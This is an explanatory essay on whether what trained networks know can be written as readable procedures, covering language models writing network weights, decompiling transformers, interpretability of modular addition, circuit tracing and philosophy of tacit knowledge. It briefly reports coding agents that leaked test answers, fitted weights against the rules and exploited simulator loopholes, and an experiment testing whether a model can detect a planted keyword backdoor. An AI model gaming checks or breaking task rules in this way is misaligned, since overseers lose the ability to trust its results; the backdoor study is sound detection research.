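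The comparison makes the written network look better than it should. The Turing Institute's researchers point out that others have reported a score of 679 for a well-tuned PPO, though perhaps under different conditions. But the basic result held up in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, where three new networks from Astra scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra also wrote networks for a mirrored and an upside-down version of the game that the researchers had made up, and these networks averaged 515. The network for the ordinary game scored almost nothing on those versions, so Astra was not simply recalling a network it had seen.

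Only 815 of the original network's 20,486 weights are nonzero. Some of its units calculate where the ball will land, and others move the paddle there. Codex's program began the same way. When the Turing Institute's researchers asked Astra for Python programs instead of weights, the programs scored higher than its networks, which reached only half to two-thirds of the programs' scores.

Other groups quickly tried the method elsewhere. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) used weights written by language models to steer a real tractor. *WeightBench* (2026) found that models can write working controllers into an empty network but lack the precision to repair or compress a large language model without damaging it.

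According to *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a report by the Chinese news outlet IT之家, the MIT group found that Astra raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent by changing 0.016 per cent of its weights. The model had been repeating itself until it ran out of room to answer, and the edit mostly stopped this. With a second model that rarely repeated itself, the best result was a rise from 6.8 to 7.7 per cent. Astra had evidently reduced the repetition in the first model without writing any mathematics into the weights.

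### Twenty unpublished games

Chandan Singh had a coding agent set every weight of small transformers for ten simple algorithmic tasks. His report, also from November 2026, describes several ways such results can mislead. Test answers leaked, agents fitted weights to data when the rules forbade it, and some networks were just lookup tables. Lehmann designed his experiment with these problems in mind.

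Each of Lehmann's 20 games has 6 to 12 levels, shown on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. Every level comes in ten visual styles, which may rotate the board, redraw the objects or change the colours. Lehmann removed about half the levels from each game's source code, along with anything that solves the game, and gave the rest to a language model. The model returned either a Python program to play the game or the weights of a network with a fixed design and 57,289 parameters. It could not train, fit or search for the weights, but in most conditions it received up to three rounds of feedback. The table shows success on the levels the model had not seen, for the four strongest models unless otherwise noted.

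| Player | Success |
|---|---|
| Python programs | 97–100% |
| Python programs that may not simulate the game or search (no feedback) | 40% |
| NumPy programs with roughly the same limits as a network | 91% |
| Networks that the models designed themselves | 68–90% |
| Written weights in the fixed network | 33–56% |
| Fixed network trained on the visible levels, best method | 11% |
| Fixed network trained to imitate a model's own Python program | 10% |
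| Copying the solution of the most similar visible level | 2.5% |

The unrestricted Python programs in the first row can contain the rules of the game and try out moves before making them. The programs in the second row could not do this, and they did about as well as the written weights. Much of the unrestricted programs' advantage therefore probably came from search, which, like minimax in chess, needs only the rules and some computing time.

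Lehmann stresses that the low results for training are weak evidence about training in general, because only the writers had read the games' source code. The fixed network could learn the missing levels, and it solved 90 per cent of the episodes there when Lehmann trained it on them too. A new set of colours still reduced its success to 26 per cent, but did not reduce the success of the weights that Astra had written. Astra knew from the source code that the colours could change. The trained network had always seen the same few colour schemes, so nothing in its training taught it to ignore colour.

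In the row on imitation, Lehmann used *distillation*, training a network to reproduce the choices of another system, in this case a program that solved more than 99 per cent of the unseen levels. The network learned to play 92 per cent of the visible starting positions but only 10 per cent of the episodes on new levels. The knowledge was in a written procedure, and training failed to extract it from the procedure's behaviour. More levels or a larger training budget might well have helped, but the result is a counterexample to the idea that training always captures more than people can write.

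When the models designed their own networks, 93 per cent of the parameters were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. The networks compute with logic, so that "A and B", for example, becomes a multiplication that gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. Lehmann calls them "programs in network form". They also lack a main attraction of networks, the ability to be trained further. When he replaced Astra's weights with random ones and trained the same designs, they solved 1 per cent. In the fixed network, random changes of one ten-millionth of the typical weight size reduced success from 51 to 31 per cent, and a standard PPO update destroyed most of that success.

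Lehmann's ban on fitting and search favours weights of this kind, so these results can't rule out that a language model could write weights like those that training produces. He also notes that Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models he tested, designed the test software and the analysis.

### An author that is itself trained

Codex and Astra are also products of training. Someone who believes that some knowledge cannot be written as a procedure could accept all of these results and still argue that training was essential, because perhaps only a trained system could have found these procedures.

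There is good evidence that a model's training affects how well it writes programs and weights. According to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, late-2025 models mostly failed to write good programs for the miniature games. By July 2026 models could write good programs but only weak networks, and by September the strongest could write good versions of both. The researchers suspect that the improvement came from further training of the same base models, perhaps on programming tasks, because the newer models split text into the same units as their predecessors. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, says in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* that it is likely that Astra can edit weights only because its training included earlier experiments in which people did so.

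This objection does not affect the compact reading, which does not depend on who writes the program. Codex's Breakout program runs without Codex, so whatever it needs to play is in its own code.

The practical reading depends only on which authors are available. If learning from experience disqualified an author, it would disqualify people too, and nobody could have written the procedure for long division. One could restrict the claim to authors who can explain how they found the procedure, but few human programmers would qualify, since people often can't say where a good idea came from.

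A narrower form of the objection seems right, because even though the knowledge of how to play Breakout is now in a readable program, the knowledge of how to find such programs remains in Codex's weights. Codex proposed changes and the game's score showed whether they worked, which fits Simon's account of discovery as a generator plus a test. But nobody can state how Codex arrived at the idea that the ball's path needed disturbing, and a system that made worse guesses might have used thousands of trials on the paddle's accuracy.

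Experiments can test how much of that second kind of knowledge a task requires. In 2018, Dennis Wilson and colleagues evolved short programs for Atari games through random changes and selection, without a language model or neural network. People chose the building blocks, which included operations for processing images. Many of the programs were competitive with trained networks, so for some games a search with no prior training can find a good procedure. Lehmann's games were new to the models but used familiar ideas, such as finding a path through a maze. To measure what a model's training contributes, researchers would have to give a coding agent and a blind search the same building blocks and number of trials.

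### Plainly coded replacements

In 2024, *Constructability*, a post by Épiphanie Gédéon and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie on the forum LessWrong, suggested replacing opaque AI systems altogether with systems that language models write in ordinary code. The models would write the code piece by piece, so that people could read and check each piece. Gédéon and Segerie were mainly interested in safety, because nobody can inspect a large trained network in this way. The results on games and fluids make the proposal look more realistic than it did in 2024, at least for tasks with exact scores and simple inputs.

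Perception is the obvious difficulty. Weng would combine the two approaches in a robot, using small trained networks to recognise objects, written code for rules, memory and safety limits, and a language model to revise the code. This would make much of the system readable, but the robot would still depend on the networks to identify what is in front of it.

Readable code can also be hard to understand. Weng warns that a rule system that only grows will become a "big ball of mud", and that coding agents have to keep simplifying it. Even a short program can be obscure. One of the flow controllers contains the constants 0.5847514 and 0.9217264, which Garnier and colleagues advise against interpreting as a physical model. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned that AI researchers were misleading themselves by giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He suggested replacing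 such a name with a meaningless one, such as G0034, and asking whether the program still seemed to understand anything. Language models are very good at choosing plausible names, so people who review their code may need to apply the same test.

Reviewers would also have to look for code that passes its tests in the wrong way. Singh's agents broke the rules against fitting. Garnier and colleagues warn that, without safeguards, an agent may exploit loopholes in the simulator, and they discarded any controller that did. A ten-line controller is easy to check, but a program that replaced a large language model might run to millions of lines, and reviewers would probably need help from other AI models to read it.

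## Reading procedures out of trained weights

Some researchers think people can write down what training finds, once training has found it. If they are right, "nobody could have written it" often means only that nobody could have written it before the system was trained.

Reading a procedure out of a trained network means more than printing its weights. The 22,000-line program made from the digit network gives the same answers by the same steps, but reading it would not teach anyone how to tell a 3 from an 8. Conversely, a short, clear rule might match a network's answers even though the network works quite differently inside. Matching a network's outputs, matching its internal steps and producing something a person can understand are therefore separate tasks, and few results accomplish all three.

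### Adding numbers on a circle

One of the best-understood trained networks does addition modulo p, which means adding two whole numbers below p and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 = 2. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to do this with p = 113, using 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs.

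The network quickly got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*. By the working definition of knowledge, the network at first had little more than a stored list.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights what the network does. It treats each number as an angle on a circle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, the number a has the angle 2πka/p. The procedure has four steps:

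1. Look up the sine and cosine of the angles for a and b.
2. Combine them into the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b, using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is largest when c is the right answer.
4. Repeat this for several frequencies, add up the scores and choose the candidate with the highest total.

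For example, let p = 5, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 4. Each number is 72° further round the circle than the one before, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Their cosines are −0.81 and 0.31, and their sines are −0.59 and −0.95. The first identity gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, and the second gives 0.59. These are the cosine and sine of 144°, the position of 2. The scores are:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
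|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The network chooses 2, which is the remainder when 7 is divided by 5.

With p = 113, a single frequency would give the right answer and its closest rivals almost the same score. For k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The trained network uses five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2, because the five waves all peak together only at the right answer.

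A formula like this might fit a network's answers by accident, so Nanda and colleagues checked it in several ways. A sum of the five cosines, with one fitted coefficient each, explained 95 per cent of the variance in the scores the network gives to all candidates. When they used the formula's scores in place of the network's own, the error on new pairs went down. They also found ten combinations of units in the middle of the network that carry the sines and cosines of a + b. In each combination, the expected term explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance.

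The most convincing check was to remove parts of the network's computation. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others improved performance slightly. This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because a network may contain a pattern that it doesn't use.

The recovered procedure therefore matches both the outputs and the internal steps, and anyone who remembers school trigonometry can follow it. It is also much shorter than the trained state. A network with these dimensions has about 227,000 parameters, while the procedure needs five frequencies, five coefficients and a few lines of code, so the compact reading is false for this network. The practical reading was already known to be false, because a programmer can write (a + b) % 113. But few programmers would think of using trigonometry to add two whole numbers, so reading the weights revealed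 a method that people would probably not have written.

It also explained the sudden improvement. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network performed at each stage of training when they kept only the five frequencies. This measure improved steadily long before accuracy on new pairs did. The procedure had been forming gradually. Training in this experiment penalised large weights, and accuracy jumped when training removed the memorised answers.

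### Several procedures for one task

Networks trained on this task do not all use the same procedure. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks very similar to the first one often average the two points on the circle instead of combining them by the identities above. In the example with p = 5, the midpoint between 3 and 4 lies in the direction 252°. Doubling this angle gives 504°, which is equivalent to 144°, the same result as before.

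This method works less well when the two points are far apart, because their midpoint is then closer to the centre. The midpoint is 0.81 from the centre for 3 and 4 but 0.31 for 3 and 0, so the signal for 3 and 0 is much weaker. Networks often run several imperfect copies of the method in parallel, and two numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency may not be at another. Which method a network learns depends on its width and on how strongly it uses attention (the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between positions), and the change from one method to the other is abrupt.

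*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods are versions of a more abstract one, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies that a number from 0 to 14 is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. For example, only 11 leaves remainders of 2 and 1. Since 113 is prime, it can't be factored this way, but each frequency roughly narrows down the answer, and together the frequencies leave one candidate. Whether two networks contain the same procedure can therefore depend on how much detail the description includes.

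The trigonometric method also appears in a very different type of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator trained to do modular addition with pictures in place of numbers. The generator, too, turns its inputs into periodic features and combines them using the same trigonometric identities.

Multiplication modulo p looked harder to read. Networks learn it, but earlier studies found that they seemed to use all the frequencies, which suggested a less intelligible method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was a result of putting the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 starting from 2⁰ are 1, 2, 4 and 3, and then they repeat. So 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², and one can multiply 3 by 4 by adding the exponents. They add up to 5, which is equivalent to 1 because the powers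 repeat every four steps, so the answer is 2¹, or 2, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 5. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, they found that the network used only a few frequencies and did the same kind of addition on a circle.

The multiplication network turned out to be readable, and other networks that nobody can read today may be too. But the researchers knew that the task was multiplication, and mathematicians have long known that logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Someone reading a network that evaluates chess positions has no such hint about where to look.

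### Decompilers for transformers

*Decompilation* means translating a network's parameters into a readable program with the same behaviour. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) automated this for small transformers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. RASP is a programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer, such as selecting positions in a string and averaging the values there.

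The decompiler begins with an exact translation of the network, which exists whenever the network's normalisation steps can be replaced by simpler linear ones. Like the printout of the digit network, this translation is far too long to be useful. It has 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string. The decompiler then deletes every part whose removal hardly changes the network's behaviour and, where possible, replaces tables of learned numbers with standard operations such as "select the previous position".

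The remaining program has three lines. It calculates each character's share of the string, uses the shares as scores and chooses the character with the highest score. In "abbab", a has a share of 0.4 and b has 0.6, so the answer is b. Huang and colleagues also trained ten one-layer networks on this task from different random starting weights. After pruning, the networks had seven different wiring diagrams, but all ten gave the same program. Much of the difference between one trained network and another therefore has nothing to do with the task.

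A less obvious program checks brackets nested at most four deep and determines which symbols can come next. Its only inputs are the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker that begins every string. The marker occurs exactly once, so its share is the share of a single symbol. Another opening bracket is allowed if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the marker's share.

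Huang and colleagues trained their networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if, on at least 90 per cent of inputs, the program and the network gave the same response at every position that mattered.

| Type of task | Tasks | Network also works on longer strings | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms such as sorting and copying | 11 | 8 | 8 |
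| Formal languages such as nested brackets | 17 | 14 | 9 |

None of the networks that failed on longer strings could be decompiled. The three algorithmic failures were copying strings with repeated symbols, binary addition, and telling whether the number of 1s is even or odd. Where decompilation succeeded, the programs meet the standard of agreeing with the network on 90 per cent of inputs. They also follow its internal steps fairly closely, because the decompiler builds them from the weights. Most are readable, though a person sometimes has to study a table of numbers to see what one line does. A program that agrees with a network on 90 per cent of inputs may be wrong about the rest, but the pattern of successes and failures supports the view that networks which generalise well often contain a short procedure.

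The failures are harder to interpret. The decompiler worked for brackets nested up to two, four or twelve deep but not for three, although the task is almost the same. There the method failed at the normalisation step, so the result is weak evidence about whether the network contains a procedure. Huang and colleagues also examined six networks that were nearly perfect on strings of up to 50 symbols but did much worse on the longest ones. They could decompile three of the six when a program had to match only the short strings. The other three gave correct answers on new short strings by some means that the decompiler couldn't express briefly. This is modest evidence against the idea that reliable behaviour always comes from a readable procedure.

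Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, make the procedure easier to read out by training a network designed to be readable. Each attention head can fetch only one earlier value, and each small sub-network combines only two numbers. Training starts with soft mixtures of the possible choices and gradually narrows them to definite ones. Statistical tests then identify which value each head fetches, and a search program looks for a formula that reproduces each sub-network.

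One of their tasks was XOR. For two bits x and y, the extracted program calculates

v = 3.57(x − 0.41)(y − 0.41) − 0.61

and then outputs −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17y. These constants look arbitrary, but multiplying out the brackets gives x + y − 2xy, apart from rounding. This is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1, and otherwise 0. Here ordinary algebra was enough to turn an opaque program into one that people can understand.

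The extracted programs were always right on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole numbers. They scored 99 per cent on binary addition, 98 per cent on balanced brackets, 67 per cent on a task involving division by three, and 2 per cent on a physics task called "magnetic". But Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules the search program's arithmetic couldn't express, and they acknowledge that their design makes a transformer less powerful in order to make it readable. The results show that training can find a short procedure when one exists and the network's design allows little else.

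They also found that they could steer the network towards a different procedure for the same data. In a task about a spring, it normally learned that each output y depends on the two previous outputs and the current input x:

y(t) = y(t − 1) − y(t − 2) + x(t).

When they hid those two outputs, it learned y(t) = −y(t − 3) + x(t) + x(t − 1) instead. Substituting the first equation into itself gives the second, so both are correct. Even a perfect decompiler would recover only the procedure that a particular network learned, and other procedures may also be correct.

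### A perfect match on weights that nobody trained

The most impressive match between a network and a recovered program comes from a network that was never trained. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* describes an experiment on the Breakout network whose weights GPT-6 Astra wrote directly. In separate sessions, the researchers gave Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 those weights and the game's rules and source code, and asked for equivalent Python programs. The models could analyse the numbers with Python but were told not to run the network or simulate the game.

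Both models finished within about six minutes. Each program chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and across 1,000 games both programs had the same average score as the network, 502.9. Both models identified two units that register the ball's direction and four that calculate which column it will land in, allowing for bounces off the walls. This matches the design Astra described when it wrote the network, so the result includes all three achievements.

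Decompiling the written network is poor evidence about training, however, because it recovered a procedure that an author had put there. Few of the network's weights are nonzero, and many of those are in the hundreds, so its units act like switches. A network trained on the game with PPO uses nearly all its weights, and half of them are smaller than 0.08.

Models did less well with trained game networks. The researchers trained networks on three games outside the original experiments and gave Astra the raw weights but no tools. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but it described the player as hitting a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stand still. In a game where an asteroid dodges bullets from a spaceship, it never identified that the ship fires them. In a shooting game, it worked out in one of three attempts that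 "up" and "down" fire shots.

A simple picture of the first layer shows much of what Astra got right, namely where each kind of object tends to appear on the board. The picture leaves out what the actions do, which a program would need to match the network's play. Astra therefore partly understood the trained networks but had no program that matched their outputs or their steps.

### Copying a network from the outside

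Other researchers work from a network's behaviour instead of its weights. In *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026) study simulated creatures that wander over a grid, eat grass and pass on their network's 300 weights to their offspring with random changes. They record what a creature senses and does, and a transformer turns these records into a formula of at most 30 symbols that describes the creature's behaviour. One such formula means "go wherever there is most grass".

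The transformer learned this from random formulas and the actions they produce, so it needed no examples of evolved creatures. On average, its formulas matched the creatures' actions more often than a genetic algorithm's did, and it was much faster. But the method is designed only to match outputs. A formula may be easy to understand and still be wrong about why the network acts as it does, in which case the two could produce different actions in situations that the records don't cover. The difference can be large. In Lehmann's experiment, a network imitated a written program almost perfectly on familiar levels and then failed on new ones.

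Sometimes an exact copy of the network is not desirable. *Teacher-Aware Evolution of Heuristic Programs from Learned Optimization Policies* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses trained networks to guide a language model that writes programs. One of its problems is scheduling jobs that compete for machines, where a program repeatedly picks the next operation and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. A sample of each candidate program's decisions is compared with what the network would have chosen. The language model uses the disagreements to revise the program, but the final choice of program depends only on how good its schedules are.

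With ten jobs on ten machines, the resulting programs produced schedules that took 913 units of time on average, compared with 977 and 988 for two trained networks. Similar methods without a network's guidance reached 921 and 925, so most of the advantage over the trained networks came from the search for programs, and the guidance added a little. The programs also ran about seven times faster than the quicker of the two networks. The weights did contain knowledge useful for scheduling, but using it to guide the search gave better schedules than writing it down exactly would have.

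### Tracing circuits in language models

All these networks are tiny compared with the ones behind chatbots. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied. But they expect it may contain short programs for particular jobs. Their decompiler found one such program in a network that copies strings without repeated symbols. The program finds where the current symbol appeared before and outputs the symbol that came next. Researchers had already found parts that do this, called *induction heads*, in real language models.

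Anthropic made a more ambitious attempt in March 2025 with *Circuit Tracing*, by Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues, and a companion paper on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained millions of *features* to stand in for some of the model's layers. Each feature is active on only a small share of texts, so people can often label it by looking at those texts. For a given prompt, the researchers drew a graph of the features that led to the answer.

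When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which led to features for "say Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Like removing frequencies in modular addition, this swap shows that the model uses the intermediate step.

The model's method for adding 36 and 59 is further from what people learn at school. One path estimates the sum, while another computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model gave the usual method of carrying the 1. Like Polanyi's experts, it evidently can't report its own procedure, but somebody who looks inside the model can describe at least part of it.

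For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the substitute chose the same next token as the original in only about half of the cases tested. The researchers can correct a graph for a single prompt so that it reproduces the model's answer, but the correction itself is unexplained. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model attends to, without explaining why. Lindsey and colleagues said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. So they could match and understand some internal steps for some prompts, but they had no program that could replace the model.

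Even a complete graph for one prompt would not be a procedure. Huang and colleagues point out that such circuits usually depend on the length and wording of the input. A circuit that copies a string of five symbols doesn't specify what happens with six, whereas their copying program works for any length the network can handle.

### Training networks with few connections

In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train language models whose computations would be less tangled, instead of untangling them afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

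For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still perform the task when they fixed every other unit at its average value. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar overall ability.

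One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit uses one unit that responds to any quotation mark and another that distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. A programmer could write this procedure from the description. Removing these few parts ruins the model's performance on the task. The result therefore describes both the model's outputs and the steps that produce them in a way people can understand, but only for one small part of the model's behaviour.

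Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging over the opening brackets. The researchers predicted that a long list would therefore dilute the average and cause the model to make errors, and it did. This is good evidence that they had understood the procedure, since a summary of the model's correct answers would not have suggested these errors.

These sparse models are much smaller than the models in common use, and Gao and colleagues estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary ones of the same ability. Like Zhang and colleagues' network, these models show what people can read when training is required to produce something readable. Ordinary training has no such requirement, and it may find methods that have no equivalent in a network with so few connections.

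By 2026, models were doing some of the reading themselves. According to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, the MIT group found that Astra could multiply the weight matrices of small language models to locate the heads that copy earlier text. The paper also mentions Anthropic's J-Lens, a method that produces more text about a model's inner workings than the model itself writes. The paper expresses hope that AI agents can take over some of this repetitive inspection.

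They also tested whether Astra could find hidden behaviour. They trained pairs of small language models, one of which wrote gibberish whenever a secret keyword appeared, and gave Astra only the weights as text. When the examples that taught this behaviour were present throughout training, Astra picked out the right model in all ten attempts. When they were added at the end, it was right in seven of ten, which could easily be luck. It never found the keyword or described the behaviour correctly. Where it succeeded, it had noticed that some rarely used symbols had trained values in one model and apparently untouched ones in the other, which showed that the weights were unusual but not what procedure they carried out.

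### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

In chess, researchers have no written procedure to compare the network with. Nanda and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Thomas McGrath and others, which found that AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps. Whatever it learned that no human player knew is more relevant to the question of unwritable knowledge.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search selected with worse ones it had explored. They looked for patterns of activity inside the network that separated the two, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept. They kept the concepts that could be taught to another network, meaning that training it on a few positions with a strong form of the concept improved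 its moves in other such positions. They also favoured concepts that appear more in AlphaZero's games than in human ones.

Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on several of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for further puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts to them in words. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the last round than in the first, with gains of 6 to 42 percentage points.

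Each round had only 12 to 16 puzzles, so a gain of 6 points is a single puzzle. No control group studied other positions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from a better general sense of AlphaZero's style. Still, the largest gain is about five puzzles, and it would be surprising if players at this level improved much at chess within one session for no reason.

If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they gained a kind of understanding that nobody had written as a program. The researchers extracted a list of numbers for each concept from the network, which can be used to pick out suitable positions but doesn't tell a player what to do. The grandmasters learned from examples, as Ikuko Tanaka did from the baker, but she could afterwards say what he did with the dough. The grandmasters commented only on individual positions, and nobody has yet turned their comments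 into a rule that another player or a programmer could follow.

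## Whether the trained state counts as knowledge

Under the working definition of knowledge used so far, we can say that AlphaZero knew something about chess that the four grandmasters did not, because the definition requires only a state that reliably produces correct behaviour on new cases. Many philosophers require more. On a traditional account, knowing that Paris is the capital of France means having a justified true belief, which requires some concept of France and of a capital. Nobody has shown that a set of weights has beliefs or concepts. But philosophers have also defined a weaker kind of knowledge, partly with networks in mind, and experiments can test for it.

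### Three grades of knowing a rule

In a 1990 paper, the philosopher Martin Davies distinguished three ways in which a system can be said to know a rule. Budding (2025) explains them in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". The network completes six prompts correctly, three about the Eiffel Tower and three about the Brandenburg Gate.

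The weakest grade is *conformity*, meaning that the network's answers fit a rule, such as the rule that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. But behaviour that fits one rule usually fits others. A network that tells cats from dogs may conform to both a rule about ear shape and a rule about pupil shape. The philosopher W. V. Quine made a similar objection in 1970 to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who credited speakers with tacit knowledge of grammar. Quine asked what makes one set of rules the one that guides a speaker, if several sets fit everything the speaker says and the speaker can't state any of them.

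The strongest grade is *explicit representation*, in which the system contains a statement of the rule and retrieves it to produce the answer, as Cyc does with its assertions.

Davies placed *tacit knowledge* between the two. Nothing in the system states the rule, but some structure inside does the rule's work. He set three conditions:

1. *Semantic description*: the inputs and outputs stand for something, as words about towers and cities do.
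2. *Causal systematicity*: when several input–output pairs share a pattern, one mechanism produces them all. The three Eiffel Tower prompts should go through one mechanism and the three Brandenburg Gate prompts through another.
3. *Syntactic structure*: inputs of the same kind share a physical property that sets off the right mechanism, such as a unit that is active whenever a prompt is about the Eiffel Tower.

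The second condition meets Quine's objection. Another network that had memorised the six prompts and their answers one by one would give the same answers as the first. But changing one of its stored pairs would change one answer, whereas changing the first network's shared mechanism changes three. An experimenter who can alter the networks' internals can therefore tell them apart.

This notion is stricter than some others. Chuma and colleagues call information tacit if it shapes a system's inferences but the system can't state it. By their definition, even the network that memorised six prompts has tacit knowledge.

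Budding also distinguishes two ways knowledge can be hidden. Sometimes a rule can be described but takes work to find. In other cases, the structures that guide behaviour might have no describable meaning even in principle. Only the second kind would limit what people could ever explain, and Budding points out that it depends on the vocabulary available, since a technical language may describe what everyday words can't. For example, the network for multiplication modulo p looked unreadable until researchers thought of ordering the numbers by exponent. Even a structure that nobody could ever describe could still be printed, so its existence would not make the strict reading true.

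### Symbols and patterns of activity

Davies was writing during a dispute about whether networks could explain the mind at all. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn observed that people who can think one thought can also think related ones. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl, for example, can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by supposing that thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and that the two thoughts arrange the same parts differently. A network, they argued, could just as easily represent only one of the two thoughts, so if minds were networks, it would be a coincidence that everyone who can think one can also think the other. An engineer could build a network that manipulates structured symbols, but then the symbols would explain why the two abilities go together, and the network would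 only be the hardware.

Today's language models handle both sentences easily, so networks can evidently learn to be systematic. This doesn't quite answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted to know why systematicity is guaranteed. They could say that the models learned it from text written by people who already had it.

Paul Smolensky defended networks in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988). He held that symbols and rules describe a network's behaviour approximately, much as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. One of his example networks answers questions about a simple electric circuit, such as whether the current falls if a resistance rises. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, its answers obey Ohm's law exactly, although no part of the network states the law. With less time or an inconsistent question, its answers get worse gradually.

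Smolensky also argued that a network has no fixed symbol for a thing. Its pattern of activity for coffee in "a cup of coffee" differs from the one in "drinking coffee", because the context is mixed in. Davies used this to deny that such networks have tacit knowledge. If inputs about coffee have no exact property in common, nothing ensures that the same mechanism handles them all, so the third condition fails, and therefore the second does too. Awkwardly, this puts such a network in the same class as a list of memorised answers, even if only the network can handle new prompts.

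Budding replies that the third condition is too strict. A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this is enough to send similar inputs through the same mechanism, even if they have no exact property in common. That seems plausible, but similarity alone doesn't prove it. "Hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts and tend to have similar embeddings, yet a model has to treat them differently. The argument therefore depends on the second condition, and we have to look inside a model to check whether a single mechanism is at work.

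### A single store for every belief

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon gave a reason to doubt that the trained state counts as knowledge in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). People ordinarily treat beliefs as separate items, each able to cause an action on its own. Suppose Alice wants to send e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and believes she can do either at her office. If she goes, it makes sense to ask which reason moved her.

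Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output to judge whether each of 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur", was true. A second network learned the same 16 and one more, "fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed throughout, and no weight or small group of weights in the second held the extra proposition. Every weight helped to encode every proposition, so the researchers thought it made no sense to ask which proposition had caused a particular output. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people don't have beliefs of the kind that ordinary explanations assume.

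Comparing weights is a weak test, however, because networks that have learned the same thing can have different weights throughout. Changing one network and seeing which of its answers change is more informative.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Kevin Meng and colleagues did this with language models in 2022. They first disturbed a model's activity until it no longer completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then restored the activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought the answer back. The most important pieces were in some of the model's middle layers, at the last word of the subject ("Tower"). They proposed that each of these layers works as a kind of lookup that takes in a pattern for the subject and produces a pattern for its properties. They then calculated a small change to one layer's weights that would link the tower to Rome.

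The change affected more than the sentence it was calculated for. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the new answer became more likely than the old one in about 96 per cent of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, the model's preference for the true answer fell only from 78 to 75 per cent of cases. This is roughly what Davies's second condition predicts, and Budding regards it as preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge.

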